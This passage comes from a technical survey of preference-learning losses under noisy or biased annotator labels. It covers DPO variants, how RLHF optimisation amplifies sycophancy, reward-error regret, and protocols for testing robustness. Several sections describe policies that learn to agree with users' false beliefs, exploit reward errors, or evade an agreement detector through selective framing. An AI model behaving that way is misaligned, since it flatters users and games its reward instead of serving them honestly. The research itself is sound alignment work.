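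Another approach is to predict each pair's flip rate from the pair itself. Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), by Xu and colleagues, uses a logistic regression on features such as the responses' average length, their difference in length and the size of the current reward margin. It then puts the predicted rate into the flip-aware likelihood. If the rate exceeds one half, the gradient reverses, and training treats the rejected response as the preferred one. FA-DPO can therefore correct a slice where most labels are wrong, if it estimates the flip rate correctly.

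In tests with 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO ordered 98.8% of test pairs correctly on a version of HH-RLHF with improved responses, compared with 58.6% for DPO and 62.0% for the next-best method. The corresponding figures on UltraFeedback were 70.8%, 51.9% and 54.1%.

However, Xu and colleagues created these flips with a logistic model of the kind FA-DPO fits, flipping a label whenever its simulated flip probability exceeded 80%. Real mistakes are unlikely to follow such a neat rule. The theory has a similar gap, because one theorem assumes the flip rates are known in order to recover the preferences, and another assumes the reverse. In practice, the method relies on what the language model has already learned. In one experiment, accuracy was 97 to 99% when training began by fitting the flip rates to the model's initial judgements, and 77 to 85% without this step.

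FA-DPO also cannot properly represent an annotator's bias towards longer responses. Such an annotator makes mistakes mostly when the shorter response is better, but FA-DPO's features don't encode which response is longer, so it predicts the same flip rate whether the longer response is better or worse. BA-DPO can represent this bias because its correction changes sign depending on which response is longer.

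### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, take a different approach with Hölder-DPO. They want a loss to be *redescending*, which means that a label's influence falls to zero as it contradicts the model more and more strongly. The sigmoid loss and the flip-aware likelihood have this property, but the logistic loss doesn't. With the default setting, γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss for one record is

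−3σ(z)² + 2σ(z)³.

The slope of the loss has a magnitude of 0.375 at a margin of zero but only 0.002 at −4. Its values at z and −z always add up to −1, so it is symmetric. On the 60% pair, it also pushes the worse response ahead by the largest margin allowed.

The method's guarantee assumes that a model trained on clean data would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. A developer can then look for mistakes among the labels to which the trained model assigns the lowest probability. If most annotators share a mistake, the model learns it, and the correct labels look like outliers. Deleting them makes the dataset more consistent but less accurate.

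Hölder-DPO works well when labels are flipped at random. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of conversations, it won 63.1% of comparisons, against 58.0% for DPO. Its estimates of the flip rate are less reliable. In a film-review task, the estimates were accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off, reaching only 24% when the true rate was 40%.

On the original HH-RLHF data, Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong. The true figure could be higher, given the levelling-off, but some of the flagged labels may not be mistakes. Many were for harmful requests where both responses gave the requested information, and annotators had ranked such pairs inconsistently. Removing the flagged pairs still improved the win rates of all the methods tested.

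*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives every label its own adjustable error term and penalises the size of that term. Working through the formula shows that this is equivalent to a logistic loss that becomes a straight line below a chosen margin. The loss stays convex, and its slope has a fixed limit, which also limits the influence of any one label. The paper's guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so it does not cover a bias that affects a constant share of the data.

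They did test one systematic error, annotators giving too much weight to the most recent events, in simulated robot control. The method scored higher than the logistic loss in all nine comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.22 on a scale where training on the true reward scores 1. Most of these gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

### The dispute over random and systematic error

Researchers disagree about how much annotator error threatens AI alignment. Optimists point out that neural networks tolerate a lot of random noise. For example, image classifiers can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. Pessimists reply that human mistakes are systematic and often easy to describe, so the model that best predicts human ratings also predicts the mistakes. A policy trained to maximise those ratings will then learn to produce outputs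 that people mistakenly rate highly.

The digit result is consistent with the pessimists' view because the right answer is still the most common label. Twenty random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about two, and the one correct label brings the right digit up to about three. The same mix of random and correct labels for a pair of responses gives a flip rate of 48%, which a model can overcome with roughly 440 times as much data. If the wrong response gets most of the labels, extra data makes the model more likely to prefer it.

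The optimists' better argument is that a language model might learn what annotators were trying to reward and ignore some of their mistakes. The model has learned a great deal about the world before it sees any preference labels, and training on those labels changes it only to a limited extent. Pessimists answer that the model has also learned how people can be misled, which makes annotators' errors easier to predict.

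The experiments by Ferrara and colleagues give some support to both sides. DPO readily learned the planted preference for certain names, although the names had nothing to do with answer quality. With real annotators, the labels favoured long responses and Markdown about equally, but DPO clearly increased only length in the smaller model's output. The model's use of Markdown rose by 3.5 percentage points, less than the uncertainty in the measurement. Even so, the implied reward predicted the annotators' choices better when the responses differed in Markdown, which suggests the reward had learned a preference for formatting that barely showed in the output. A bias in the labels therefore doesn't determine how much the policy's behaviour will change, and a policy that looks unaffected may still have a biased reward.

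## How policy optimisation enlarges a reward error

A policy can be more biased than the annotators even when the reward model reproduces their bias exactly. Suppose the 60% majority from the previous section favours a response that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. A reward model trained with the logistic loss then scores the agreeing response higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which matches the annotators' bias without adding to it.

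Under the standard RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the base model's odds of agreeing by e^(0.41κ), which is 1.5^κ. The share of agreeing answers then depends on the base model and on the optimisation strength κ:

| Base model agrees | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 5 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1.2% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 36.8% |
| 20% of the time | 23.4% | 27.3% | 65.5% | 93.5% |
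| 50% of the time | 55.1% | 60.0% | 88.4% | 98.3% |

Every policy in the table agrees more often than its base model, but only some agree more often than the annotators. Here too, whether a policy has "amplified" the bias depends on whether it is compared with its base model or with the annotators.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the policy matches the reward model's probabilities only if κ is 1 and the base model assigns every response the same probability. They report that at κ = 10, a preference above 70% becomes a share above 99%. By the same formula, a preference of 61.3% is enough to produce that share. Real base models are also far from uniform. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-2-7B, the model usually assigned one a much higher probability than the other.

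Their remedy replaces the penalty for diverging from the base model with a bonus for varied output, so the best policy reproduces the reward model's probabilities. This would keep the policy from agreeing more often than the annotators' 60%. But in its pure form it would also raise a base model that agreed 1% of the time to 60%, so it protects minority opinions but doesn't correct annotators' mistakes.

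### The covariance theorem

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, generalises this calculation to any reward and any behaviour. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The derivation starts from the best policy for a prompt,

π_κ(y) = π_base(y) e^(κr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(κr) over the base model's responses. Let g(y) be 1 if response y agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The policy's rate of agreement is the base model's average of g × e^(κr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base model's own rate gives

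change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(κr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the base model's responses. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight e^(κr) than correcting ones. If P is the base model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses, the change is

P(1 − P)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

In the example with P = 0.5 and κ = 5, m₁ is 7.59, m₀ is 1 and Z is 4.30. The policy's probability rises by 0.38, from 50% to 88%.

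The factor P(1 − P) is small when the base model is confident. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but this holds only for moderate κ. With a gap of ln 1.5, raising κ to about 11 turns a base model that agrees 1% of the time into a policy that agrees half the time.

When optimisation is weak, e^(κr) is close to 1 + κr, so the change is roughly κP(1 − P) times the difference between the two groups' average rewards. This approximation works well at κ = 1, where it predicts a rise of 10.1 points and the true rise is 10. At κ = 5 it predicts 51 points instead of 38.

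Strong optimisation can even move a policy towards the kind of response with the lower average reward. Suppose all correcting responses have a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 3. (This reverses the roles in one of the paper's counterexamples.) The average reward is 1 for correcting and 0.03 for agreeing, and at κ = 1 a base model that agrees half the time becomes a policy that agrees 30% of the time. At κ = 5 the policy agrees 99.5% of the time, because stronger optimisation puts most of the probability on the few agreeing responses with a reward of 3. A developer who checks only average rewards, or only a lightly optimised policy, would miss this.

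### The best-of-N version

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy, by sampling N responses from the base model and returning the one with the highest reward. For this method, Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than the given one. The formula assumes that ties don't occur.

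Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the rewards, so multiplying them all by ten does not change which response it selects. If every response that agrees with the user scores slightly above every response that corrects them, it returns a correction only when all N samples are corrections. With a base model that agrees half the time, the share of agreeing answers rises to 75% for N = 2 and 97% for N = 5. These shares are the same whether 51% or 99% of the labels favoured agreement.

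Real rewards also vary for reasons unrelated to agreement, which reduces the effect. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each group and agreement adds 0.41, the share for N = 2 is only 56%. How much best-of-N favours agreement therefore depends on the size of the bias relative to the other differences in reward.

### From labels to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues connect the reward gap to the labels using mixed pairs, each with one agreeing and one correcting response. Their bias statistic B is the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, B equals the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. In the opening example, B is ln 1.5.

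Counting labels isn't a substitute for calculating B. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat any correction with probability 60%, while the remaining tenth are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09 because the absurd responses have strongly negative log-odds of winning. The paper proves that B can be negative even when agreeing responses win nearly every comparison.

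However, even a correct B can mislead, because its sign predicts only the effect of very weak optimisation. In this example, with an even base model, the policy agrees more often than the base model once κ exceeds about 0.1, and agrees 57% of the time at κ = 1. Optimisation mostly drops the absurd responses and keeps the plausible ones that agree. Comparing m₁ and m₀ directly at the κ the developer plans to use is safer.

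If the preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. This guarantee is fairly demanding. With probabilities between 10% and 90% and B = 0.41, it ensures a positive gap only if ε is below 3.6 percentage points. The paper also constructs four responses for which B is 0.32 and the learned gap is −0.07.

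Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may reward agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that if the second reason matters, the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. A developer could test this by having independent annotators label the same pairs.

### How often reward models favour agreement

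The paper's experiments used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

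This is a large share for questions with a known answer, but the reward models still favoured correction on most prompts. A reward model indifferent to agreement would favour the agreeing group about half the time by chance. Optimisation can therefore increase sycophancy on many prompts, but the figures don't establish that it does so on average. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, likewise interprets the paper as showing that the bias in the comparisons determines whether optimisation increases or decreases sycophancy.

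The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, and a reward model may score the agreeing responses higher for their encouraging tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. In one of the listed prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a mistake.

They then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and fell on the others. Some success was to be expected, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses. The result is still useful because it shows that the tilt carried over from responses written to specification to another model's ordinary responses.

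The paper also reports that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from. This is weaker evidence, because the PPO model was an existing public one, apparently trained with a different reward model from the three in the study.

The theory assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any reward function, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. The percentages in the first table describe that optimum, which training moves towards but usually doesn't reach.

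### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base model, the one closest to the ordinary RLHF policy results from

λ = max(0, log(m₁/m₀) / κ).

In the opening example, λ is ln 1.5 for every κ, which cancels the gap and returns the policy to 50%. When rewards vary within each group, λ generally changes with κ. A separate λ for each prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty that prevents an increase on average over prompts with false beliefs.

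The penalty keeps the policy from becoming worse than the base model, but the right outcome may be much better than the base model. If every careful annotator prefers the correction, an accurate reward would push agreement well below 50%. The method also needs a detector for agreement and a way to identify false beliefs. The policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

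### Comparing losses at the same usefulness

Only the product of κ and the reward affects the trained policy. Doubling every reward and halving κ leaves the policy unchanged, so the size of a reward gap means little without κ. This complicates comparisons with symmetric losses such as the sigmoid loss, where the developer's choice of bound or regularisation could make the gap 0.4 or 40.

A fairer comparison sets κ separately for each loss so that the policies perform equally well on other prompts. In the following worked example, which is not a published result, 60% of labels favour agreement on the biased prompts, and 80% favour the better of two responses on clear prompts. The base model chooses each response half the time, and labels are unlimited. The last column gives the share of agreeing answers when κ is just high enough for the policy to choose the better response on 90% of clear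 prompts.

| Loss | Gap on biased prompts | Agreeing at κ = 1 | Agreeing at κ = 5 | Agreeing at equal usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, s = 0.1 | 0.32 | 58.0% | 83.4% | 66.3% |
| Logistic | 0.41 | 60.0% | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| Flip-aware, ρ = 0.1 | 0.51 | 62.5% | 92.8% | 64.0% |
| Hinge | 1 | 73.1% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| Sigmoid, differences limited to 2 | 2 | 88.1% | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

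At equal usefulness, the flip-aware likelihood is safest, followed by the logistic loss and then label smoothing, although the three differ by only about two points. At a fixed κ, the order is reversed. Label smoothing appears safest there only because it shrinks all rewards, which a developer would normally offset with a higher κ.

The sigmoid and hinge losses do worse at any scale, because they give the 60% majority the same lead as the 80% majority. The policy-improvement guarantee from Nishimori and colleagues does not help here, because the order on the biased prompts is wrong.

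### Low reward error with high regret

The reward error considered so far was common enough to appear in the labels. A rare error can do more damage while barely changing average accuracy. Suppose the base model gives a harmful response with probability one in a million, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2.8 points above all the others. This adds only about 0.000003 to the average reward error, but at κ = 5 the optimised policy gives the harmful response about half the time.

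Lukas (2025), summarising a paper written with Leon Lang and others, analyses this problem using *regret*, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no penalty for moving away from the base model, a small enough average error guarantees low regret, but the permitted error is proportional to how often the rarest response appears in the data. If that response has a frequency of one in a million, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00001% of the reward's range, and the bound is nearly tight.

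Penalising the policy for moving away from the base model does not remove the problem. The result for RLHF applies whenever, for every prompt, there is a bad response to which the base model gives a low enough probability. Lukas expects this to hold for real language models. One example of such a response is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. These worst-case results prove that a reward model can have low error and a bad optimal policy, but they don't show that training is likely to find such a reward model.

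In the worst case, a better learning algorithm cannot prevent policy optimisation from enlarging a reward error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner there is a true reward that forces regret of order √(Cε), plus a term that vanishes with more data. ε measures how far the available reward functions are from the true one, and C measures how poorly the data covers the responses that matter. Halving this part of the regret therefore requires cutting ε to a quarter of its value, if C stays the same.

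*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers learning from several annotators whose preferences deviate from the true ones. Adding annotators reduces the part of the regret from random variation. But if the average deviation doesn't shrink over time, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret will shrink.

Regret can be high even when no label is wrong. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies users who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model. It analyses the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the trained policy delivers, given unlimited comparisons. When RLHF and DPO limit how far the policy can move from the base model, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with how decisively users choose. It grows only linearly for Nash learning, which looks for a policy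 that no other permitted policy beats in direct comparisons.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the distribution of the errors matters too. If extreme errors are common enough (a *heavy-tailed* distribution), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the base model and being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weaker penalties for departing from the base model lead to better policies. The two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Errors caused by a preference for agreement, for example, are not.

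### What a loss can change

The training loss does not affect the base model or κ. It affects amplification by changing the size of the biased reward gap relative to the legitimate gaps, and on this measure losses that recover probabilities do clearly better than symmetric losses.

Limiting the reward's range protects against rare, extreme errors, and Kwa and colleagues list it as a way to prevent the worst case they describe. If no two rewards can differ by more than 2, the one-in-a-million response from the earlier example makes up at most 2.2% of the output at κ = 5. With the logistic loss, this limit doesn't change the gap of 0.41, so a developer can have the protection without switching to a symmetric loss.

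No loss in the table makes the policy agree less often than its base model when 60% of labels favour agreement. Making it do so requires better labels or a penalty larger than λ.

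## Testing whether a loss limits the damage

Most of the predictions so far come from worked examples that assume unlimited labels. To learn how a loss behaves on real data, researchers flip a known share of the labels in an existing dataset, train on the result and measure how much worse the reward model becomes. The experiment can make a loss look more robust than it is, depending on which labels they flip and what they measure.

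### The logistic loss under increasing noise

Wu, in the same paper as the choice-blindness trial, ran an experiment of this kind with the logistic loss and two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a randomly chosen 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and trained each model for one pass. All the models then ranked the two responses in each of the same 8,552 test pairs, which kept their original labels.

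The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, when it was still above 61%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The 4.5-point drop is about a quarter of the distance between the clean model's accuracy and chance, although Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged at moderate corruption.

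Mistakes in the test labels also hide part of the damage. If a share ρ of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)A,

so the mistakes shrink every difference between models by the factor 1 − 2ρ. With the 24% error rate estimated earlier for this dataset, the true fall at 30% swaps would be about 9 points. That is still far below 30, so by the measure applied to the digit experiment, the logistic loss dampened the added noise.

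The average margin fell faster than accuracy. Wu estimates that it halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. In theory, flipping a fraction ρ of labels at random multiplies small reward differences by 1 − 2ρ, which halves them at 25%. Noise already in the labels doesn't change this prediction, because it scales the differences by a separate factor. Larger differences shrink faster, and one of 2.7 halves at about 16%, so the smaller model's result is plausible. The larger model's result doesn't fit the theory, which predicts that every difference halves by 25%. One pass of training may have left this model short of the optimum. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more noise, but these two also differ in architecture and learning rate.

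Shrinking all the rewards by the same factor does no harm by itself, since a higher κ makes up for it. Changes in the order of the rewards matter more. The model trained with 10% swaps ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, and the one trained with 30% swaps ordered 20% differently. Two clean models trained with different random seeds would also order some pairs differently, so the right baseline is the percentage of pairs on which they differ.

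Random swaps also made the rewards depend more on length. The correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 without swaps to 0.29 with 30% swapped, although the swaps were unrelated to length. Length is probably easy to learn, so the reward model may still learn it when noise hides subtler signs of quality.

### Swaps on close pairs and the best-of-N test

Wu also trained models with the labels swapped on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both architectures, while swapping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. The smaller model disagreed with the one trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swaps and on 23% after the large-margin swaps.

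This result is hard to reconcile with the theory. If 55% of annotators prefer a response, reversing the labels changes the learned reward difference by only 0.4, compared with 5.9 if 95% prefer it. Swaps on clear pairs should therefore do more harm than swaps on close pairs. Wu does not say which model's margins defined the two groups, and the result needs replication before anyone relies on its size. It is still a good reason to test errors on close pairs separately.

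For the best-of-N test, another language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the reward model trained without swaps then scored that response. When a reward model trained without swaps made the selection, the score was 0.335 higher than for a random response. This gain shrank as the share of swaps increased and disappeared at 50%.

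Every reward model's own score for its choice (the proxy score) kept rising as N grew. This is no evidence that selection works, because adding candidates can never lower the highest score, even when the reward model is useless. The judge is also a weakness of this test, because it was trained on labels from the same annotators as the reward models and would have favored candidates that fit any bias those annotators shared.

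### When the flips follow a feature

Gao and colleagues compared random flips, Bradley-Terry randomness and random errors in the reward at matched noise rates, and found that all three did similar harm. They concluded that the rate of noise matters rather than the type. However, none of the three types favours a feature such as length.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, did test such a bias. Their method, GAPO, gives a pair less weight if a small adverse change to the policy would sharply reduce its margin. They compared it with DPO and with Dr.DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, on a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF. In one set of runs they flipped labels at random, and in another they chose the flips by length so that shorter responses appeared better. These are the shares of test pairs that each method ordered correctly:

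| Method | No added flips | 20% random | 40% random | 20% by length | 40% by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 62.9% | 57.0% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 64.9% | 59.8% | 58.3% | 52.0% |

Dr.DPO beats DPO at every rate of random flips but scores below both DPO and chance once length-based flips reach 20%. GAPO does better, though at 40% it only ties with DPO. The individual figures are rough, since DPO scored lower with 10% length-based flips (51.7%) than with 20%.

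A calculation shows why the same flip rate can do so much more damage when the flips all favor shorter responses. Suppose the longer response is better in half the pairs, and someone flips a share r of all labels, only in pairs where the longer response won. The rule "shorter is better" then matches a share ½ + r of the labels, which is 60% at r = 10% and 70% at r = 20%. A model that is right about 67% of pairs, regardless of which response is longer, matches about 64% and 60%. Length becomes the better predictor of the labels somewhere between those two rates, and Dr.DPO's accuracy collapsed in the same range.

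Many robust methods reduce the influence of labels that contradict the model. This works against random flips, but once the model has learned a length bias, correct labels that contradict the bias look like outliers, as they can with Hölder-DPO, and the method reduces their influence too. A method that outperforms others under random flips can therefore do worse than them when the label errors follow a length bias.

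In the simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the best method also depended on the type of noise. Under random flips, a correctly specified likelihood that models the flips recovered the direction of the reward weights best. The paper's own method did best when flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution. When that feature had a bell-shaped distribution, the methods behaved as they did under random flips, so a test can be too easy even if its flips depend on a feature.

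### Errors in the strength of a preference

Annotators sometimes rate how much better a response is, and they can get the strength wrong without getting the order wrong. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on ratings from −3 to 3. Their loss learns where the boundaries between the ratings lie. They corrupted a share of the ratings, either by moving them one level up or down or by replacing them with random ones, and measured average accuracy on a benchmark:

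| Ratings corrupted | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every rating by one level did no visible harm. The direction of each move was random, although Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise systematic. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. The experiment therefore shows that training can tolerate poorly calibrated ratings, but it doesn't show that training can tolerate mistakes that annotators share.

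The results in the random column are also less impressive than they look. A random rating from seven levels reverses a preference only three times in seven, so 50% corruption reverses about 21% of the preferences. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points when the share of ratings moved by one level increased from 75% to 100%, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. Afsharrad and colleagues tested only their own loss on corrupted data, so the experiment can't show whether the logistic loss would have done worse.

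### A test protocol

A fair comparison needs a test set that experts have labelled and no model trains on. It has to be larger than the sample used to diagnose the noise. If two reward models order a fifth of the pairs differently, 400 pairs measure the difference in their accuracy to within about 4.4 points, and 2,000 pairs to within 2 points. Nishimori and colleagues found gaps of only a few points between losses on language data, which a small test set could miss.

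The developer then makes several corrupted copies of the training data, with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% of labels flipped. One series has random flips. Another has the same overall rates, but the flips occur only where, say, the shorter response won. It helps to report the flip rate within that slice as well, because the damage changes character when it passes one half. For errors on close pairs, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) offers a usable design, in which a temperature setting makes flips more likely the closer the two items are. (The paper applies it to judgements about which of two preferences is stronger.)

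The copy without added flips matters as much as the others. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) separates the error that a defence causes on clean labels from the effect that flips still have despite the defence. This distinction is useful in Cho and colleagues' second experiment, where 20% random flips lowered GAPO's win rate from 35.7% to 27.8% and that of SimPO, a simpler method, from 32.1% to 25.1%. GAPO finished with the higher win rate because it started with one, although it lost slightly more to the flips (7.9 points, compared with 7.0 for SimPO).

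Every loss needs its own tuning. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that a shared learning rate is a problem when losses have gradients of different sizes, as the logistic and sigmoid losses do. Each loss should get the same number of trials. The validation labels should be as noisy as the training labels, unless the developer will have clean ones in practice. *crowd-hpo* (2025) found that tuning on clean labels brought large gains and changed the ranking of methods.

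Noisy validation labels are adequate for choosing a model when flips are random. By the formula for measured accuracy, they rank models in the same order as clean labels if ρ is below one half, apart from sampling error. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives a more general justification. When flips depend on features, noisy validation labels can select the wrong model. In the length example with r = 30%, a model that always prefers the shorter response agrees with 80% of the validation labels, while a perfect model agrees with only 70%. To expose such failures, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports test accuracy at the checkpoint selected by noisy validation, alongside the best accuracy and the average over the last few epochs.

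The final comparison should include accuracy on each slice as well as overall, especially on pairs where the planted bias and the expert label disagree. Each model's margins should be divided by the spread of its rewards. For example, Afsharrad and colleagues found that the average margin on wrongly ordered pairs was 87% smaller with their loss than with the logistic loss. But their method also limits the scale of the rewards, which may account for part of that reduction.

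The last measurement is best-of-N with an independent judge. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reserved 1,000 prompts, used each reward model to choose the best of eight responses per prompt, and scored the choices with two outside reward models. It reports the gain over a random choice from the same eight. The outside models may also favor longer responses, so experts should check some of the choices.

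The results would support different decisions:

| Result | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| A new loss leads by the same amount at every flip rate, including zero | Use it if the lead is real, but not because of label noise |
| The sigmoid loss's lead in accuracy and best-of-N grows with random flips, even after careful early stopping of the logistic loss | Sigmoid loss, if only the order of responses matters |
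| The flip-aware likelihood orders pairs as well as the logistic loss, and its probabilities match repeated expert labels better | Flip-aware likelihood, especially for training a policy with a penalty |
| The logistic loss stays within the margin of error of the others | Logistic loss |
| Every loss fails on the slice with the planted bias | Better labels or an explicit correction for that bias |

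### Common faults in robustness tests

Experiments often test only one flip rate, which can't show whether a method resists noise or would be more accurate even without it. Pan and colleagues designed much of their experiment well. They corrupted the training and validation labels, kept the test labels clean and estimated the flip rate. On PKU-SafeRLHF, correcting the loss for flips reduced the squared error from 0.089 to 0.083, and their own method reduced it to 0.057. But their main comparison gives only one set of noisy-label results for each dataset and none without added flips, so we can't tell how much of either improvement came from resisting the noise. All the methods also used features from an existing reward model, which had already learned from preference data.

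Some tests give a method the true flip rate, which only the person who planted the flips can know. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents subtractive correction for a known rate and suggests that 5 to 20% covers most real annotation. Because that range is wide, a developer should test each correction with an estimated rate, a rate that is deliberately too high, and one that is too low.

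A less noticeable problem is using the same model to create the labels and judge the results. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one reward model supplied the correct preferences, decided which pairs to filter out and scored the final policies. This is reasonable for studying deliberately added noise, but it can't reveal a bias in that reward model. When language models are the judges, the problem can favour one method over another. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that most judges strongly preferred models trained on data that the judge itself had generated. If training with one loss reproduces the labelling model's preferences more closely, a judge with the same preferences will rate the resulting model higher, whether or not its responses are better.
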